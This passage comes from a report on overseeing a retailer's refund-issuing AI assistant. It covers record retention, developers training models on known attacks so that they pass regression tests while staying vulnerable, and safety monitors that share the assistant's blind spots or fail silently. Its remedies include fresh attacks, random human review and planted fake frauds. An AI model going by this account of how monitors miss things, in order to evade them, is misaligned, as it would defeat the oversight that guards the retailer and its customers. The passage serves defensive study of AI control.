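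Claims can also lapse too easily. If every small change to the assistant's instructions suspends the refund feature, managers will press staff to renew claims without looking at the evidence. Speakers at the Eurofi seminar similarly warned against treating DORA as a box-ticking exercise.

### Privacy

Customers tell the assistant about their homes, their money and sometimes their health. A retailer that stores every conversation for safety reasons creates a new collection of private data that someone could steal. The EU Code suggests logging methods that protect privacy, but investigators may later need the details those methods remove.

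The retailer can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. It could keep the amount, the order number and the approval for every refund, and the full conversation only when a monitor flags it or staff select it for a random check. But if a fraud comes to light after a year, the conversations that would explain it may be gone. A company has to decide beforehand how much of this evidence it is willing to lose, and tell its customers what it keeps.

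### Training to the test

A developer that reruns the same attacks at every update will be tempted to train its model on them, or may do so by accident. The model could then pass every regression test while remaining open to slightly different attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. But when the developer runs the model, it could still see the questions, because they pass through its servers. The EU Code therefore forbids signatories from training on external evaluators' test runs without permission.

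The retailer can check for this problem by having someone write new attacks of the same kinds. If none of 200 old attacks works after an update but 12 of 200 new ones do, the old attacks' success rate has become a poor estimate of the risk from new ones. The retailer should still keep the old attacks to check whether past repairs hold.

### Monitors that miss things

A monitor can share the assistant's blind spots, especially if both come from the same family of models, so improper refunds may have gone through even when it flags nothing. The retailer can measure part of this problem by having a person read a random sample of the refunds that the monitor didn't flag. If all 300 refunds in a sample are genuine, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 percent on the share of unflagged refunds that are improper. That could still mean 15 improper refunds a month, costing up to 30,000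 dollars, so the retailer may want a larger sample.

The person reading the sample may be fooled too, so it helps to have some checks that don't depend on anyone's reading of a conversation. The weekly stock count exposed the warehouse fraud even though every refund looked proper on screen.

Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing, as Anthropic found with an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The retailer could send a few fake frauds through a test account each week and check whether the monitor flags them. If the monitor has failed altogether, staff would find out within days. They would learn less about whether it catches frauds unlike the fake ones, so the retailer should occasionally change who invents the fakes.
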